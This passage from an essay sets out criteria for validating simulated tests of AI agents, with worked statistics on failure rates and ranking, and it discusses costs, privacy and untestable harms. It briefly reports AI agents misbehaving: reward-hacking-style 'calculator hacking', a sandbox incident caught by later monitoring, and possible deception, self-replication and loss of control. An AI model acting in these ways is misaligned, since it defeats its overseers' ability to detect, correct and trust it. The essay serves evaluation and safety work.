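Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time in the original test, 92% when given the correct objective, and 61% when given a wrong one. If this test is the only evidence that one model is 5 points better than another, the comparison fails the criterion, because the gap may exist only because the models inferred different objectives.

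These measurements are uncertain. Uuk and colleagues had three raters judge the quality of the evidence on eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "highly implausible" under strict scoring and "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. It was the only property whose verdict switched between implausible and plausible. A developer should therefore publish the scores under each stated objective rather than calculate a single corrected score.

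### 7. Register forecasts and publish the errors

Publicly registering a forecast and its scoring rule stops a developer from adjusting the simulation, perhaps unintentionally, until it matches known results.

The record of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows why every version should stay public. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with estimates based on difficult prompts, for nine kinds of forbidden content:

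| Version | Simulation more accurate | Probability of so large an average advantage by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 7 of 9 | 13% |
| After improving the simulation, before seeing the results | 8 of 9 | 0.6% |
| After correcting an error in the prompt-based estimates | 6 of 9 | 4.7% |

A reader who saw only the middle row would be far too confident. The researchers made the correction after seeing the results, so they do not treat the last row as confirmation. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 fail this criterion because the company published them but never properly checked them.

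### 8. Compare kinds of failure as well as averages

A simulation can predict an agent's failure rate exactly and still be wrong about how the agent fails. A company might then prepare for lost deliveries when the agent's real fault is granting improper refunds. An average can also hide a defect in the test itself. Caban mentions airline booking tasks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

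To compare kinds of failure, people who don't know where each run came from should sort the failed runs into categories that the developer fixed in advance. The developer can then calculate:

coverage = real failures of kinds seen in simulation / all real failures

If 45 of 60 real failures belong to kinds that appeared in simulation, coverage is 75%. The other 15 need separate attention, especially if they include the most harmful failures. Reading the logs can also show that one obstacle dominates the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of website pop-ups that stop every agent, so the scores measure little of how well agents handle the rest of the task.

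### 9. Revalidate when the model, tools or users change

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. The same applies to checks of simulations, because a different brand of equipment can change how far a simulator's passes can be trusted. When Zhan and colleagues repeated their trials in an office and a second home, the software never reported the wrong state. The lamps there were a different brand and updated their reported state only after the device had confirmed the command, which prevented the error seen in the first home.

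After any important change, the developer should repeat a small matched comparison and check whether the new errors are within the range of the old ones. A company fails this criterion if it checks its simulated customers against shoppers in one country and then relies on that result when it opens in another.

### Matching the criteria to the use

Each use in this table also needs everything in the rows above it:

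| Use | Criteria to add | Evidence needed from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Name the claim | None, but a person should confirm the fault from the log |
| Ranking models | Change only the setting; cover the full time; beat the baseline; check with other simulators and people; measure what the agent thinks is being tested | Results for several models in both settings |
| Forecasting rates | Register forecasts; compare kinds of failure; revalidate after changes | Measured rates from earlier releases |
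| Clearing an agent for high-stakes use | None, but apply all nine more strictly | A limited, monitored trial with a way to stop the agent |

Finding a fault requires the least evidence, because one genuine example proves that the agent can fail in that way. An error that affects every model equally can leave their ranking correct, but it will distort a forecast of how often a behavior occurs. Clearing an agent for high-stakes use is hardest, because the developer has to show that a failure rarely or never happens.

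Rankings need more models than most comparisons have. Researchers can measure the agreement between a simulated ranking and a real one with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. With six models, a correlation of 0.83 or stronger, in either direction, occurs by chance 5.8% of the time, so significance at the 5% level requires the next possible value, 0.89. The threshold falls to about 0.65 with ten models, and with four, even a perfect match is not significant.

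A simulation's rankings can correlate significantly with real performance and still put the wrong model first. Suppose the simulation ranks six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and their real order is B, A, C, D, F, E. Four models are one place off, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 0.89. The simulation passes, but a company that followed it would buy A when B is better. Adding some obviously weak models would raise the correlation further without helping the company choose between A and B.

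### A worked example

The rates in this example are invented. A company wants an agent to handle 10,000 customer requests a month. In simulation, the agent fails in 4% of requests. Its predecessor failed in 3% of real requests, so the naive baseline is 3%. After release, the real rate turns out to be 6%:

- Error of the simulation: 6 / 4 = 1.5
- Error of the naive baseline: 6 / 3 = 2

The simulation correctly predicted an increase and came closer than the baseline, but a company that had hired enough staff for 400 failures a month would face 600. The simulation was closer partly because the rate rose so much. If the real rate had been below √(3 × 4), or about 3.5%, where the two forecasts have equal errors, the baseline would have been closer.

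The simulation was probably biased, so more runs would probably not have fixed the forecast. If the 4% came from 1,000 runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 3.0% to 5.4%, which does not include the real rate.

The company also worries about a severe failure, such as sending one customer's bank details to another. It has seen none in 3,000 independent simulated runs. If the true rate in the simulation is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

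(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

This bound applies only inside the simulation. If the simulation understated the real rate 21-fold, as OpenAI's did for calculator hacking, the bound would rise to about 2.1%, and the maximum number of severe failures a month would rise from 10 to 210. The factor of 21 is only an illustration, since it was OpenAI's worst error for GPT-5.4. If the simulated tools make the failure impossible, multiplying the bound by any factor can't correct it.

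The runs also have to be independent. Zhan and colleagues warn that repeated trials in one home are not independent deployments, and six of the eight sessions in their second round produced identical results. Suppose the company's 3,000 runs were 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and every run of a scenario ended the same way. The company would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 9.5% before allowing for errors in the simulation.

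The calculation also assumes that the company would notice a single severe failure. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed more cautiously that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. With both assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The simpler formula, which assumes that one example is enough, would have given about 1 in 230,000.

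*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking, when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, whether the same action would be justified under each. If the company could tolerate 10 severe failures a month but not 210, it should not yet let the agent work alone. It could have a person approve every message that contains account details until it has enough real data to narrow the range.

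### Comparison with published proposals

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) proposes five levels for assessing world models, which are AI models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Developers use these models to test robots and self-driving cars. At the lowest level, the generated video only has to look realistic. The next three levels require it to respond to the agent's actions, stay within declared limits, and let researchers tell the simulator's failures from the agent's. At the highest level, success in simulation must correlate with measured success in reality.

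The ladder separates realism from prediction, a distinction that also matters for business games. When Oefinger and colleagues applied its lower levels to two driving models, the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions. They also require a simulator to have declared limits, which is sensible because a simulator that can reject an unfamiliar case is safer than one that always returns a result.

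A ladder of criteria that doesn't let a simulator skip a level is too strict for uses that don't need every level. For example, a text-only office looks nothing like a real one but might still rank agents correctly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes a ladder with eight levels but cautions that the levels measure several partly independent things. It also finds that researchers sometimes use evidence from the lower levels to support claims that need the higher ones, which is a good reason to match the criteria to the use.

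The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commits the companies that sign it to external validity when they evaluate systemic risks. It suggests that they could show this by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. Documentation is useful but not sufficient, because even a perfect description of the Lake 227 bottles would not have shown how much the missing air mattered. The criteria above therefore ask for a measured comparison. The Code is stricter than these criteria in that it normally requires evaluations by independent outsiders as well.

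Caban also proposes a stricter standard when the stakes are higher, but his standard is for agreement between graders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, he proposes at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Many researchers would have to change what they report to meet this standard, because 26 of the 55 papers he surveyed gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

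*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal threshold for accuracy. It says an assessor should justify the evidence required for each claim, considering how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. It also warns against averaging, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another. For the same reason, the nine criteria should not be combined into a single score. A one-hour simulation of a harm that takes a month to develop is inadequate even if it meets the other eight criteria.

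### Cost, privacy and control of the data

Validation is expensive. A small company that cannot afford it can still use simulations to find faults, but should not publish failure rates that it has never checked. For a large developer, validation may save money. Suppose the developer wants to show that a severe failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 real runs, and must allow for a 21-fold error in its simulation. It would need about 630,000 simulated runs without a failure. At $104 each, the price of a simulated vending year with GPT-6 Sol, these would cost about $65 million. If a comparison with real use showed that the error was at most 3-fold, 90,000 runs costing about $9 million would be enough. However, developers can measure this error only for failures common enough to observe, and it may be larger for rare ones.

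Privacy is a more serious objection, because records of real use contain people's messages, files and health questions. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details, excluded temporary chats, and published only totals and statistical comparisons. Excluding data leaves gaps in the forecast, but a business customer could help fill one by running the grader on its own computers and sending the developer only the counts. The developer could then check whether the rates differ for that customer, without reading its data.

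Developers also control most of the data, so they could publish their accurate forecasts and withhold the rest. One remedy is to use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Zhan and colleagues used hashes to lock their forecasts and thresholds before the final tests. A developer could publish the hash of a confidential forecast before release and reveal the forecast later. It would also have to state in advance how many forecasts it was registering. Otherwise, it could register a hundred and reveal only the best.

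To check that the developer counted the real failures honestly, an outside auditor needs access to a random sample of production records, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A hash doesn't prove that the count was honest, and the public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used are too rough a substitute for these records.

### Harms too dangerous to test in the field

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication and found none with high external validity. They think high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. No responsible researcher would let an agent attack a real power grid to check a simulation's prediction. If Uuk and colleagues are right, simulated evaluations of the most serious harms cannot meet the table's criteria for the strictest use.

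When researchers cannot safely test a behavior, they can study a harmless one with a similar structure as a partial substitute. Zhan and colleagues tested lights because they could not safely rehearse the same errors with heaters or burners. A developer could likewise check whether its simulation predicts how often an agent ignores restrictions on unimportant files. A simulation that predicts this badly should not be trusted to predict what the agent will do with important files. Even if the prediction is accurate, the developer still has to assume that the agent treats important files the same way, and an agent that reasons about consequences may not.

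Developers can also test their safeguards. After the sandbox incident and others like it, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its agent had misbehaved and reran the agent in them with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the monitoring's designers already knew about those incidents, and a new kind of failure might be harder to catch.

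A limited release with good monitoring is reasonable when people can detect and reverse a failure. But Uuk and colleagues point out that people might be unable to detect or reverse the most severe losses of control, so monitoring after release is necessary but not sufficient. In those cases, a developer should treat the real failure rate as unknown, however many simulated runs the agent has passed. It should withhold the access that would make such a failure possible, unless it can justify the risk without relying on the simulated rate.
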